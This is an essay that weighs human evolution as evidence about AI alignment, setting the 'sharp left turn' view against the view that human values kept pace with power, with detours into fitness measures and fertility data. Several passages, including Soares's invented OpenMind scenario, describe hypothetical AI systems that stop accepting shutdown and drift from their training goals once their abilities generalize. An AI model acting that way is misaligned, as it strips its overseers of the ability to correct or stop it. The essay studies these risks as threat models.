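# Human history as evidence about AI alignment: values that kept pace with power, or a sharp left turn away from evolution's goal

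## Two readings of the same history

Human evolution comes up often in arguments about whether people can control powerful artificial intelligence. These arguments concern alignment, the degree to which a system pursues what its makers intended. Natural selection favored whatever helped genes to spread, and it produced humans, a species with general intelligence. Many humans now use contraception and choose small families. AI developers also rely on an automatic process to shape systems that they do not design piece by piece, and many hope it will produce general intelligence. Some writers conclude that a powerful AI will drop the goal its makers trained it on, as humans dropped reproduction. Others argue that human values held up well as human power grew.

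### The basic terms

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems, contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers choose a training objective, a score that training pushes the system to improve, rather than setting the parameters by hand. The standard training method, gradient descent, makes many small changes to the parameters, each chosen to improve the score.

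Training is an outer process that shapes a system. The system may then learn or pursue aims of its own, which is the inner process. When parents praise a child for practicing the piano, the praise is the outer process. The child may come to love music or to love praise, and it is hard to tell which while the parents are in the room.

Generalization is how far a skill or a value learned in one setting carries over to settings that training never included. For example, someone who learned to drive in a small car can usually drive a van. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it later faces. A driver who took every lesson in summer experiences it when first driving on ice.

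In biology, inclusive fitness is an organism's success in passing on its genes, including its effect on relatives' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. A childless aunt can therefore have inclusive fitness through the nieces she helps. A child shares half of a parent's genes by descent, and a niece shares on average a quarter of her aunt's, so two nieces who survive only because their aunt fed them count as much as one child of her own.

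In the comparison with AI, natural selection corresponds to training, inclusive fitness to the score, and a human mind with its own wants to the inner process. Selection never intended anything, so the word "alignment" is slightly loose here. Whether selection has anything like a goal is a separate dispute.

### The left-turn reading

Two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave the pessimistic reading its best-known statements in 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that AI much smarter than people would kill everyone. One is that training a system hard on an exact score does not instill that score as a goal it keeps pursuing when circumstances change. His evidence is that natural selection shaped people by a single simple criterion, which they do not explicitly pursue.

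In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares compares apes with their human descendants. An ape eats because it is hungry and mates because mating feels good. It cannot understand that either act spreads its genes, so its behavior gives no hint of what it would do if it could. Humans can understand this, but they did not start eating and mating for the sake of inclusive fitness. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to replace their enjoyment of food with a fitness calculation. Soares adds that smarter humans are eager to have more accurate beliefs but show no interest in rewiring their brains so that a good meal appeals only as a means to having descendants.

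Kaj Sotala summarizes the argument, which he doubts, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. The first premise is that evolution optimized humans for inclusive fitness. The second is that humans did not end up explicitly optimizing for it, as contraception shows. The conclusion is that if people optimize an AI for human values, they should not expect it to explicitly optimize for those values. Sotala calls the first premise technically incorrect and the second misleading at best.

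His summary leaves out speed, which matters a great deal to Soares. The "sharp left turn" hypothesis combines two claims that rest on different facts: that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new domains, and that its alignment will fail to follow.

The claim about abilities starts from the Moon landing. Humans got there using abilities that had evolved for other purposes, without many generations of selection among rocket engineers. Soares notes that on measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, the curve for life on Earth bends sharply once humans begin to build machines. He and Yudkowsky give similar explanations for this. Questions about how the world works have something like a single right answer, and a creature with a wrong belief makes wrong predictions and runs into trouble. Creatures can therefore learn the same lessons about how to think from very different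 tasks.

The claim about alignment is that goals get no such correction. As long as sex reliably leads to offspring, an animal that wants sex and an animal that wants offspring do about equally well, so selection barely favors one over the other. Yudkowsky argues more generally that reality does not "hit back" at an aim that fits the score in the training cases but departs from it elsewhere. Soares thinks a system's new abilities would even work against the restraints its makers had trained into it, because a system that is good at pursuing goals has a reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its goals are.

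A reader can accept one half of the sharp left turn reading and reject the other. Human abilities may have leapt while the old aims came along, or the aims may have drifted too gradually to count as a sharp turn. Yudkowsky's rough chronology bears on the second possibility. He has modern humans emerging over some 50,000 years, with farming arriving about 40,000 years in, and even farming did not immediately break the tie to reproduction. Contraception came much later, in a burst of new technology, when people were also reflecting on themselves more and taking more of their behavior from culture. He expects AI to follow the same order, with a long stretch of apparent success and then many failures at about the same time. The burst was fast compared with natural selection, which needs generations to respond, but it is less clear that it would be fast compared with a training process that developers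 can rerun.

Soares illustrates the worry with an invented company called OpenMind. Its staff train AI systems in video games and simulated worlds. The systems pursue objectives that the staff describe in English, let certain characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then the systems' abilities spread far beyond the training environments. The systems still judge situations accurately, but their training to accept shutdown no longer works.

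On this view, good behavior before the turn is weak evidence about behavior after it. Soares admits that people who are skeptical now will therefore probably stay skeptical until it is too late. The argument also has to rely heavily on the human case. Yudkowsky is content with that because he regards human evolution as the only observed case of an outer process producing a general intelligence. He suspects that readers who prefer other comparisons are explaining away the one warning they have.

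### The keeping-pace reading

The optimistic reading is older. J. Storrs Hall gave it in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, in response to an earlier fear that a psychopathic AI might appear almost overnight and take over. On Hall's account, people forty thousand years ago lived in tribes of a few hundred and were more or less constantly at war. Their descendants have essentially the same genes, including the genetic basis of the moral sense, but live more or less at peace in societies that span a continent. Since the genes hardly changed, Hall credits ideas for the improvement and argues that "the reason we have gotten better is mostly because we have gotten smarter."

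Hall sees ethics as accumulated knowledge, like science, and thinks one of its main lessons is that honesty is beneficial in the long run. As part of his evidence, he cites a 2006 World Bank survey that put wealth in high-income countries at $439,063 per person, about four-fifths of it intangible, meaning education, skills and the value of institutions such as the rule of law. In low-income countries the total was $7,532, about three-fifths of it intangible. These figures show that sound institutions and wealth go together, but not that intelligence produced either one, so Hall's forecast that AIs stand a very good chance of being better moral creatures than people rests mostly on the long historical trend. He still considers it almost certain that someone will build an AI without a conscience, and he wants developers to start from traits that a self-improving AI would have reason to keep,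 such as an understanding of economics and game theory.

The idea came up again in 2022, in a form closer to engineering, on LessWrong, the online forum where much of this dispute has taken place. On this view, people seem to have remained pretty well aligned with values such as kindness even as their abilities grew enormously. If something in people keeps those values steady, AI designers might be able to find out what it is and copy it. This claim is more modest than Hall's because it requires only that human norms survived the growth in power, not that they improved.

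Scott Sumner, a macroeconomist best known for his writing on monetary policy, sides with improvement. He talked with Soares in 2025 at LessOnline, a gathering of bloggers and LessWrong readers. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, reports that Sumner saw a pattern of agents becoming more ethical as they become more intelligent and sounded cautiously optimistic that it would continue beyond the human level. Sumner defended a fuller version in a separate debate at the same event, which the podcast Doom Debates released that June as *Will AI Have a Moral Compass?*

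### Different yardsticks

A couple who use contraception, stop at one child and give a tenth of their income to feed strangers' children on another continent are doing poorly by the measure of inclusive fitness, but well by norms that many people now profess. The left-turn reading is that humans moved away from inclusive fitness, while the keeping-pace reading is that their norms and restraint grew along with their power. Both readings can be true of the species, as of the couple, because they use different measures.

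Some facts even support both readings. Hall's story of widening peace is partly about the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a person or society thinks matter. A wider circle looks like progress to someone who shares modern norms, but judged by reproduction, costly care for distant strangers looks like another way human wants have drifted from evolution's goal.

Yudkowsky and Soares can accept that people are kind. *Human Values Are Contingent*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, treats kindness as a happy accident. Early hominids had to predict friends and rivals, and the best model each had of another brain was its own. The page suggests that people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe because they use their own brains as models in this way. If kindness did begin this way, a mind that learned to predict people by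 some other route would not necessarily be kind.

Sumner's standard also differs from the one in the definition of alignment, which is what a system's makers intended. McCluskey reports in *Further Thoughts on AI Ethics* (2025) that Sumner thinks an unaligned AI is likely to have better ethics than an aligned one. Someone who holds that view might welcome an AI that abandoned its training objective.

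A different optimistic claim, that humans have done well by evolution's own standard, is easy to confuse with the keeping-pace reading. Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) that humans are a triumph by that standard, because intelligence enormously increased the number of copies of human genes. He adds that if intelligent species commonly destroyed themselves by turning away from reproduction, there should be traces of them, such as the ruined cities of early relatives of the elephant, and he knows of none. Katja Grace similarly finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection" in *Have we really forsaken natural selection*. Cannell and Grace judge humans by the same standard as the left-turn reading but disagree that humans fail it, whereas Hall and Sumner use a different standard.

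Even so, Cannell and Soares are partly addressing different questions, which is easier to see in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* because it sets their passages together. Soares describes what people have in mind when they eat and mate, while Cannell counts the results, and a species can multiply even if its members don't care about multiplying. One reader objected to Grace that her argument supports a forecast that AI will be good at surviving, not that it will do what people tried to train it to do.

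For AI, then, the right standard depends on which role in human history developers most resemble. The left-turn reading compares them to natural selection. On that reading, human decency is little comfort, since an AI could be decent by its own standards and still have abandoned its developers' objective. The keeping-pace reading treats developers as closer to parents and teachers, who often succeed in passing norms on to the next generation. Quintin Pope rejects the comparison to natural selection in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, arguing that the human leap had causes specific to evolution.

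The first reader to comment on Soares's essay objected more generally that AI will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any solution to alignment will exploit at least one of the differences. The reader concluded that the human example cannot rule out a proposal until someone has separated the similarities from the differences. The same reader asked whether raising a child should count as a real example of developing an intelligence. If it does, Yudkowsky's single case becomes one among billions, and in most of them the new mind ends up with values its parents would recognize. But children start with human brains and inborn sources of pleasure, pain and social feeling, which an untrained neural network lacks.

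## What natural selection selects for, and whether that is a goal

Whether humans have succeeded or failed by evolution's standard depends on the measure of success. Biologists use several measures, which often agree but give different results for humans, whose population has grown enormously even though many people limit the size of their families.

### Fitness and Hamilton's rule

By the simplest measure, an organism's fitness is the number of its offspring that survive to breed. If a moth has 300 offspring and 1% of them survive to breed, its fitness is 3. Gene variants have fitnesses too. Suppose moths with a variant for dark wings average 4 surviving offspring while the rest average 3. If the two kinds start out equally common, dark moths will make up almost 90% of the population seven generations later.

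Inclusive fitness, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton introduced in 1964, adds an organism's effects on its relatives' reproduction to its own reproduction. Hamilton first removed the effects of neighbors' help or harm from the organism's own total, so that no offspring would be counted twice. In some species, young animals put off breeding to help raise their relatives' young, and later get help with their own. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, credit this later help to the animals that give it, not to the one that receives it.

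Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors a gene for helping when rb > c, where r is how closely the helper and recipient are related, b is the number of offspring the recipient gains, and c is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings, r is one half. Suppose a rare gene leads its carriers to give up one offspring so that a sister can raise three more. Then rb is 1.5 and c is 1. The lost offspring would have had a one-in-two chance of carrying the gene, so the gene loses half a copy on average. Each of the sister's extra offspring has a one-in-four chance, so the gene gains three-quarters of a copy and spreads. If the sister gained only 1.5 offspring, the gene would gain three-eighths of a copy, less than it lost, and selection would remove it.

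Biologists still disagree about how to calculate inclusive fitness. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues recently proposed replacing it with "folk inclusive fitness", which doesn't remove the offspring an individual owes to others' help, as Hamilton's measure does. They argued that removing them would leave a termite queen with no fitness, since she owes all her offspring to her workers. Wild and West reply that Hamilton removed only the effects of help that departs from the population's average. They also calculate that the folk measure, without a further correction, would favor help between full siblings whenever b is greater than c. It would therefore wrongly predict that the gene spreads when the sister gains 1.5 offspring.

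Biologists also disagree about how widely Hamilton's rule applies. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) reports opinions ranging from "almost never" to "as widely as natural selection itself". Biologists do agree that the simple rule works when the effects on offspring add up independently. That condition would fail if, for example, two hunters together caught more than twice as much as one does alone. In *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design*, Levin and Grafen (2019) accept this weakness but defend inclusive fitness as a working guide. They argue that when its assumptions hold, selection produces organisms that act as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness.

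### Share of the population versus number of copies

Helping random strangers does not make a gene variant more common relative to its alternatives, even though any two people share nearly all of their DNA. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is measured relative to the rest of the population, and Levin and Grafen set it at zero for a randomly chosen member. A random stranger is exactly as likely as the average person to carry a given variant, so helping strangers adds copies of the variant and its alternatives in the proportions they already had. This would be true even of a variant that doubled everyone's offspring.

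Selection can thus favor a gene that ruins the species. A writer who goes by TekhneMakre described such a gene in the comments on Cannell's essay, and some made-up numbers show how it works. Let p be the share of the population that carries the gene. Carriers leave 1.05 times as many offspring as others, but the gene also multiplies everyone's reproduction by 1 − 0.1p. Assume that offspring always take after their parents. The odds of carrying the gene, which are carriers divided by non-carriers, then change as follows:

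next odds = [1.05 × p × (1 − 0.1p)] ÷ [(1 − p) × (1 − 0.1p)] = 1.05 × p ÷ (1 − p)

The gene harms carriers and non-carriers equally, so the harm doesn't change the ratio of carriers to non-carriers, however severe it is. That ratio grows by 5% every generation, which takes the gene from 1% of the population to 99% in about 188 generations.

Suppose the population was exactly replacing itself before the gene appeared. Each generation is then (1 + 0.05p) × (1 − 0.1p) times the size of the last. The loss is tiny at first, but once nearly everyone carries the gene, the population shrinks by about 5.5% a generation. A population that began at one million would fall to about 6,000 by the time the gene reached 99%. The number of carriers would rise from 10,000 to about 240,000 and then fall to about 6,000, so the gene would end up with fewer copies than it started with, even though nearly everyone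 carried it.

The reverse gene, which slightly harms its carriers and benefits everyone, would disappear. These numbers leave out some protection that real populations have, since survivors may have more to eat as the population shrinks. TekhneMakre also allows that selection comes closer to favoring total copies while a species is expanding into unused territory, until that territory is full.

Some genes spread despite doing harm. Manser, Lindholm and colleagues (2011), in *Polyandry and the Decrease of a Selfish Genetic Element*, studied one in wild house mice, a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype. A male with one copy passes it to up to 90% of his offspring, instead of the usual half. Embryos with two copies die. The t haplotype's share of the population fell over five and a half years, which those two effects could not explain, so even a strong transmission advantage does not guarantee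 that a gene will take over. *Selfish genetic elements* describes a more extreme case that Hamilton modeled in 1967. A Y chromosome that made males produce mostly Y-bearing sperm would spread until the population had too few females, and could drive the species extinct.

Biologists call this kind of outcome "evolutionary suicide". *Approaches to Macroevolution* lists large body size in mammals, which selection can favor, among the traits that may raise the risk of extinction. Outright evolutionary suicide occurs in many mathematical models of ecology but has had little study in living populations, according to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*. The models show that selection has no general safeguard against driving a species extinct, but not how often this happens in nature.

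### Cannell's count

Cannell uses the other measure in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*. He suggests that evolution's utility function (a score for how good an outcome is) is something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. He gives a typical great ape species a score of 1 and humans a score above 10,000. The human population of eight billion is more than 10,000 times that of any ape species with fewer than 800,000 members.

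Cannell compares Soares's complaint that people do not think about inclusive fitness to criticizing one part of a machine that works. He argues that a brain that runs on about 20 watts could not calculate how each action affects the spread of its genes, so it does better with rough substitutes. He also thinks it doesn't matter that many individuals leave no descendants, because selection works through such failures, and in many species only a tiny fraction of individuals reproduce.

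Cannell gives a more formal version in the dialogue with TekhneMakre, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*. For the last 10,000 years or so, human brains have reshaped the world to suit what they want, and the resulting world scores extremely high on fitness. Cannell concludes that any mismatch between what brains want and what evolution favors had little effect. He counts only extinction or near-extinction as failure, because that is what pessimists expect from AI.

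The evidence doesn't fully support this conclusion. TekhneMakre points out that people build technology for their own reasons, that technology brings power, and that more copies of human DNA follow as a side effect. Those copies are evidence of what people wanted only if people would still have produced them when doing so conflicted with something else they wanted. One reader of Cannell's essay suggested measuring success by total body mass, and by that measure cattle do better than humans. Cattle have so much total mass because people breed them for food, which isn't evidence of what cattle want.

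Cannell and TekhneMakre also disagree about what may count as evidence. TekhneMakre expects humans to score very low on fitness once they have the power to do whatever they like. Cannell calls this argument circular because it uses a forecast of failure to prove failure. TekhneMakre replies that people's present wishes are evidence: few men are eager to donate sperm, and some people hope to abandon DNA altogether. Cannell points to men who go to great lengths to donate sperm, and a few who have committed felonies to father more children. Those men show that selection can produce people who pursue something close to fitness, but their rarity supports TekhneMakre's view.

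Cannell qualifies his conclusion by noting that a large population is usually better aligned than its worst members, because individual oddities average out. If a single AI suddenly took over the world, he says, the right comparison would be a single medieval person taking over by magic. He estimates a 50% to 90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness, and he agrees that this leaves a high risk of disaster.

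### Selection between groups and species

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection was never a search for a high count. The dialogue distinguishes "General Evolution", the tendency of anything that copies itself well to become common, from "Lineage Evolution", the particular history of selection that led to one species. TekhneMakre argues that Lineage Evolution was responsible for nearly all of the design of human brains, and that it sorted genes by their share of a population. Humanity may still look like a success for General Evolution, but treating the most striking result of a search as its aim makes misalignment impossible by definition.

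This kind of selection does not measure growth in the human population. If every variant of every human gene became 10,000 times as numerous, no variant would have become more common relative to the others.

Cannell answers that selection also works on groups and species. A gene that spreads by harming its neighbors may destroy the local population it lives in, and populations without the gene can then take over the territory. He points to the defenses organisms have evolved against DNA that harms the body by copying itself. He also compares evolution to a corporation, where much of the innovation may come from rivalry among employees even though the corporation as a whole pursues profit.

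Most of the evidence favors TekhneMakre, though biologists recognize selection between groups. Selection between individuals is far stronger than selection between groups, according to *Does senescence promote fitness in Caenorhabditis elegans by causing death?*, which discusses whether aging could have evolved for the good of a population. *The Meaning of Death*, a paper on parasites whose cells kill themselves, describes adaptation by whole groups as possible only in exceptional circumstances, because competition between individuals usually destroys the benefits of cooperation.

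Cannell's example of genetic defenses also has a simpler explanation. As *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* explains, a selfish gene that spreads while harming its carriers creates selection for other genes that suppress it. A suppressor can spread without competition between species, because its carriers do better than other members of their own species. The corporation comparison has a different weakness. A species with a harmful gene has no equivalent of the owners who can see profits falling and replace the managers, and extinction comes too late to correct anything in that species.

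Even so, Cannell can concede the point about frequency and keep part of his case. He says his argument does not depend on the exact score, as long as humans are not a failure by it, and relative frequency cannot show that they are. The shares of all the variants of a gene add up to 100% whether a species has eight billion members or is about to die out, so this measure can score genes and the individuals who carry them, but not the species as a whole.

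### Whether selection has a goal

By the end of the dialogue, TekhneMakre had dropped one claim, that humans are misaligned with evolution, reasoning that evolution has no utility function for them to be misaligned with. It does not plan ahead or prefer one distant future to another. TekhneMakre compares it to a program that searches for fast computer chip layouts. The program narrows an enormous number of layouts to a few very good ones, but it has no goals for anything outside the chip.

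TekhneMakre therefore distinguishes two kinds of misalignment. A mind is "selection-misaligned" if it pursues something other than what a process selected it for, and "values-misaligned" if it acts against the goals of another agent that made it. On this account, humans are selection-misaligned with the history that produced them, but nothing can be values-misaligned with evolution, because evolution is not an agent. Cannell disagrees because he counts any process that steadily pushes a population in one direction as an optimizer, and calls that direction its utility function.

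The difference is partly about words, but it affects what the human case can show about AI. Developers have intentions as well as a training objective. Human evolution can at most show that a mind may come to want something other than what the selecting process rewarded. It can't show how well a training objective captures its developers' intentions, because no one had intentions for humans.

Sotala makes a more radical objection. He denies that selection had a single target, and treats fitness as a measure of how strongly selection favors whatever it is favoring at the time. To show this, he imagines breeding for light wings in a group of 100 moths, of which 36 are light, 48 are in between and 16 are dark. All the light moths breed, along with three-quarters of the in-between ones and half of the dark ones. If each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the wing-color gene, the light variant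 goes from 120 copies to 5,400 and the dark variant from 80 to 2,600. Dividing each variant's new count by its old one gives fitnesses of 45 for light and 32.5 for dark.

Sotala says that he was breeding the moths for light wings, and that it would be strange to describe this as breeding them for fitness. The two fitness figures measure how strongly he preferred one color. The arithmetic would be the same if hungry birds did the choosing.

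In nature the favored trait also keeps changing. When soot blackened parts of industrial England, dark moths became common because birds had more trouble spotting them, and when the air cleared the light ones came back. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes a poison and its antidote can wipe out its rivals. Once every survivor has the antidote, making the poison wastes energy, and strains that stop making it do better. The antidote is then useless and disappears too, which leaves the population vulnerable again to strains that make the poison. Selection can even lower average fitness, as when tall plants shade out short ones and then have to put so much energy into their trunks that they produce less fruit.

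Sotala concludes that selection gave humans many separate wants, including sex, children and making art, and that people still have them. In his view, people who have small families are weighing these wants against each other in new conditions rather than abandoning a goal. He takes this as weak evidence that an AI trained toward one unchanging target would stick to it even better than humans have stuck to their wants.

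The best reply came from a reader of his essay, who pointed out that the favored color of a wild moth does not change at random. Dark moths or light moths became common depending on which survived better. A breeder picks a color and then makes moths of that color reproduce more, while in the wild the surroundings determine which moths survive, and therefore which color becomes common. Reproduction explains every change in color, so it is a better candidate for the target than any color. The reader compared this to AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go partly by playing against itself. A tactic that wins early in training may lose once opponents learn to counter it, but the program is still scored on winning.

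The same reader argued that the warning about AI does not depend on there being a single target. It depends only on drives that led to reproduction in the environment where they evolved and now lead to other results. This is most likely with abstract drives such as curiosity, because they don't specify a particular behavior. Curiosity once helped people find edible plants, and it now leads some of them to build rockets, a behavior that selection never had a chance to favor or disfavor.

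Sotala accepts this form of the argument but rejects the stronger claim that human history shows behavior departing so far from its original purpose that it becomes unrecognizable. He says people in the distant past would not have understood how modern doctors wiped out smallpox, but they hated disease too and might have celebrated the doctors as heroes. He and his critic agree that old drives can have new consequences, but not on whether the change is large enough to call a sharp left turn.

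### What each measure implies about humans

Philosophers of biology have argued for decades over what fitness is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes one camp, including Mohan Matthen and André Ariew, that treats the fitness of traits as a measure of evolutionary change and not a cause of it, much as Sotala does. A larger camp treats an individual's fitness as a propensity, like the fragility of a glass that may never break. A fit animal can have bad luck and leave no young, but on this view its fitness still helps explain what usually happens to animals like it.

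The propensity is hard to define exactly, because two animals with the same average number of offspring can have lines that grow at different rates. Suppose one animal has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. If their offspring breed in the same way, the first line multiplies by four every two years and the second only by three. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey propose defining the propensity by how fast an individual's descendants can be expected to multiply over an unlimited number of generations. Under this definition, a line that is certain to die out eventually scores zero, however large it grows first.

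| Measure | What it implies about humans |
|---|---|
| Number of gene copies | A triumph so far, by Cannell's estimate of more than 10,000 times a typical great ape |
| A gene's share of the population | No verdict on the species, only on particular genes and their carriers |
| Inclusive fitness | Many individuals fall well short of what they could achieve if they tried |
| The particular traits that selection favored | Largely intact, according to Sotala |
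| Long-run growth of a line of descent | Undecided, since it depends on the future |

None of these measures is correct for every purpose, but some better describe what selection designed organisms to do. According to Wild and West, selection could lead organisms to maximize a quantity only if the organism controls it and selection favors genes that increase it. The number of human gene copies in the world fails both conditions, because no individual controls it and the harmful gene spreads while reducing it. Inclusive fitness meets both within its assumptions, so it is the strongest candidate.

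This supports the left-turn reading's choice of standard, but not its conclusion. Inclusive fitness describes how well-adapted organisms behave in the conditions that shaped them. It does not describe their motives, and by itself it does not show how far their behavior should drift when the conditions change. Cannell's count is the more direct measure of whether the rise of human intelligence wiped out the genes that built it, and so far it has not.

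## How far people have departed from reproduction

If inclusive fitness is the right standard, the left-turn reading implies that people pass up chances to have more descendants. Birth statistics show that they do so on a very large scale. It is harder to say how much this differs from their ancestors' behavior, or what it reveals about people's desires.

### Births and family size

The United Nations' *World Fertility 2024* (2025) puts global fertility at 2.2 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990 and about 5 in the 1960s. Where few children die young, each generation replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman. Fertility is below that level in 55% of countries and territories, where more than two-thirds of the world's people live. In China, South Korea, Singapore and Ukraine, it is below 1.

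The world's population is still growing, because the large generations born a few decades ago are now having children and older people are living longer. StatisticsTimes' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses UN data, puts it at 8.30 billion in 2026. In *Terra Incognita*, Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that global fertility has probably already fallen below replacement, for the first time ever. Qazinform's news report on the paper, *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, gives their figures. They put the true global replacement rate at about 2.20 children per woman, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. The UN estimates fertility in 2026 at 2.23, but they calculate at most 2.19 after adjusting for recent birth registrations. They admit that so small a difference could be measurement error. They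 expect the population to peak at around nine billion in about 2056, while the UN's main projection peaks at 10.29 billion in 2084.

The recent fall has happened mostly in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. In 2025, the fertility rate was 0.87 in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick doubt that smartphones or housing costs can explain the pattern. They conjecture that modern life, with its large organizations and formal credentials, makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in individual decisions can then lower fertility quickly. If half the women in a generation have one child fewer, its fertility drops from 1.8 to 1.3. The economists find no economic force that would return it to 2.1. Geruso and Spears (2026) also report, in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, that where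 women's lifetime births have fallen to a low level, they have not rebounded.

In one respect these figures exaggerate the break with the past. For most of prehistory the human population barely grew, so the average woman must have had only slightly more than two children who survived to reproduce, which is about how many children the average woman has today. Women then lost many children to hunger and disease, whereas many parents now could raise far more than they do. As Grace describes it, the usual accusation against humans is that if they cared about spreading their genes, such a rich age would be full of families with fifty children.

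### What people say they want

Low fertility would be weaker evidence for the left-turn reading if people wanted large families and could not have them. The UN's population agency, UNFPA, surveyed 14,000 people in 14 countries for a 2025 report. *The "real fertility crisis"?* (Nater, 2025) summarizes the results for Population Connection, a group concerned about population growth. Among respondents aged 50 and over, 31% had fewer children than they wanted, 12% had more, and 38% had the number they wanted. The rest did not know or would not answer.

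Two was the most common ideal number of children in every country. About 40% of women in South Korea, where fertility is about 0.8, wanted two children, as did 34% of women in Nigeria, where fertility is 4.3. Only 21% of Nigerian women wanted four or more. Across all the countries, 11% of women wanted at least four children and 8% wanted none. If "four or more" is counted as four, the women who named a number wanted an average of about 2.1 children. If they all had the number they wanted, the population would roughly replace itself, although births would rise a great deal in South Korea and fall in Nigeria.

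UNFPA has since surveyed 108,926 internet users aged 18 to 39 in 73 countries and territories. They are not a representative sample of young adults, but the pattern is similar. Two children was the most common ideal in five of seven regional groups, according to UNFPA's *Lives, Choices and Futures* (2026). According to Heute's *9 von 10 jungen Erwachsenen wollen Kinder*, an Austrian news report, only 9% wanted no children, and about a quarter of those aged 35 to 39 had fewer than they had wanted by that age. In UNFPA's *Young adults want relationships, children and hopeful futures* (2026), 72% rated money and housing as an important barrier to having children, and 80% gave the joy of having children as a key reason for wanting them.

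These answers suggest that the wish for children has declined less in modern times than birth rates have. But most people want only a few children to love and raise, far fewer than they could manage. The answers may also reflect people's circumstances. Someone who has seen only small families, or who expects never to afford a house, may name two as the ideal without having considered six.

### Birth control before modern contraception

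Modern contraception makes it much easier to stop at two children. Of the 1.9 billion women of reproductive age in 2021, 874 million used a modern method, according to WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2023). This is a little under half, but many of the others were pregnant, trying to conceive or not sexually active. Among women who wanted to avoid pregnancy in 2024, nearly 78% used a modern method, according to *Did you know?* in N-IUSSP, an online magazine about population research. UN News' *Around 224 million women still don’t access family planning* (2025) reports that the number of users worldwide has doubled since 1990.

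People limited their families long before modern contraceptives existed. In the second century BC, the historian Polybius complained that Greek couples were raising only one or two children in order to bring them up in comfort. The physician Soranus, writing about 250 years later, recommended blocking the cervix with substances such as old olive oil, honey or cedar resin. Some parents abandoned or killed newborns. In a letter from 1 BC, a man in Alexandria told his pregnant wife to keep the baby if it was a boy and cast it out if it was a girl. French birth rates began falling in the late eighteenth century, before anyone mass-produced rubber condoms, and historians attribute much of the decline to withdrawal.

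These cases count against Yudkowsky's chronology, in which sex and reproduction stayed linked until a late burst of technology separated them. The wish to have fewer children is old, and some people acted on it with the means they had.

However, limiting family size can increase the number of descendants a person leaves. A mother who abandons a newborn in a famine may save the toddler she is still nursing, when both would have died if she had tried to feed them. The Greeks Polybius described may have had more descendants by leaving a fortune to only one or two heirs, if rich heirs had more surviving children than poor ones.

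*Socio-economic status is a social construct with heritable components and genetic consequences* describes a study of about 15,000 English men's wills from the sixteenth to the twentieth century, in which the wealthiest men left nearly twice as many offspring as the poorest. Poorer families probably lost more of their children, and richer men had better chances of marrying. After the Industrial Revolution the relationship reversed in much of the world, and people with higher incomes had fewer children. This reversal is better evidence of a late break from evolution's goal than the arrival of any contraceptive, because people kept seeking wealth even though it no longer brought them more descendants.

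### Whether people care about their genes

A couple who cared only about leaving descendants might still have few children if they were short of money. Soares therefore asks what people would choose if offered more fitness in exchange for something else they value. He extends his point about food to scenery and art. He would refuse to trade his enjoyment of them for a mechanism that served the same useful function better, even if the trade also made him attractive enough to make up for any mates put off by his dullness.

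His harsher version is an offer to kill a person and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. A pure fitness maximizer could hardly imagine a better offer, but most people would find it abhorrent.

Few biologists would dispute Soares's conclusion. In the late 1980s, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rejected the idea that people make decisions by trying to maximize fitness. They proposed that natural selection had built many specialized mechanisms, each dealing with something that usually correlated with fitness, such as food, mates or kin.

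But if people never aimed at fitness, the fact that they do not aim at it now is not evidence of a turn. One LessWrong reader observed that people do not seem to care much about fitness either when building Moon rockets or when picking berries. The argument for a turn has to rest on results, namely that the same wants once led to many descendants and now often do not.

*So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, combines observations about behavior with predictions. Its best observation is that sperm and egg banks pay their donors. If people badly wanted genetic descendants, they would pay the banks to take their sperm or eggs. Egg donation involves hormone injections and a medical procedure, so the payment may only compensate donors for the trouble, but sperm donation takes little effort and can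 produce many children whom the donor never has to support. Most men ignore this option, which is strong evidence that wanting children usually means wanting to raise them.

The page also notes that most tyrants never tried to use their power to have thousands of children. This is weaker evidence, because fathering thousands of children is very hard without artificial insemination. Some rulers came closer than the argument suggests. Moulay Ismail, who ruled Morocco from 1672 to 1727, reportedly fathered more than 800. His harem shows that power could still lead to a very large number of descendants, but not that he wanted them.

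The first prediction concerns an imagined treatment that would replace all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery, prevent every illness, lengthen healthy life and leave the personality unchanged. According to the page, many parents would be thrilled for their children to have it, and it would eventually become ubiquitous if it were cheap and reliable. Some parents probably would accept it, since many already love adopted children as their own. But many couples go through repeated rounds of fertility treatment before they consider adoption, which suggests that a genetic tie matters to them, or at least that they think it does. Nobody can yet replace a person's DNA in this way, so the forecast doesn't establish how far humans have already departed from evolution's goal.

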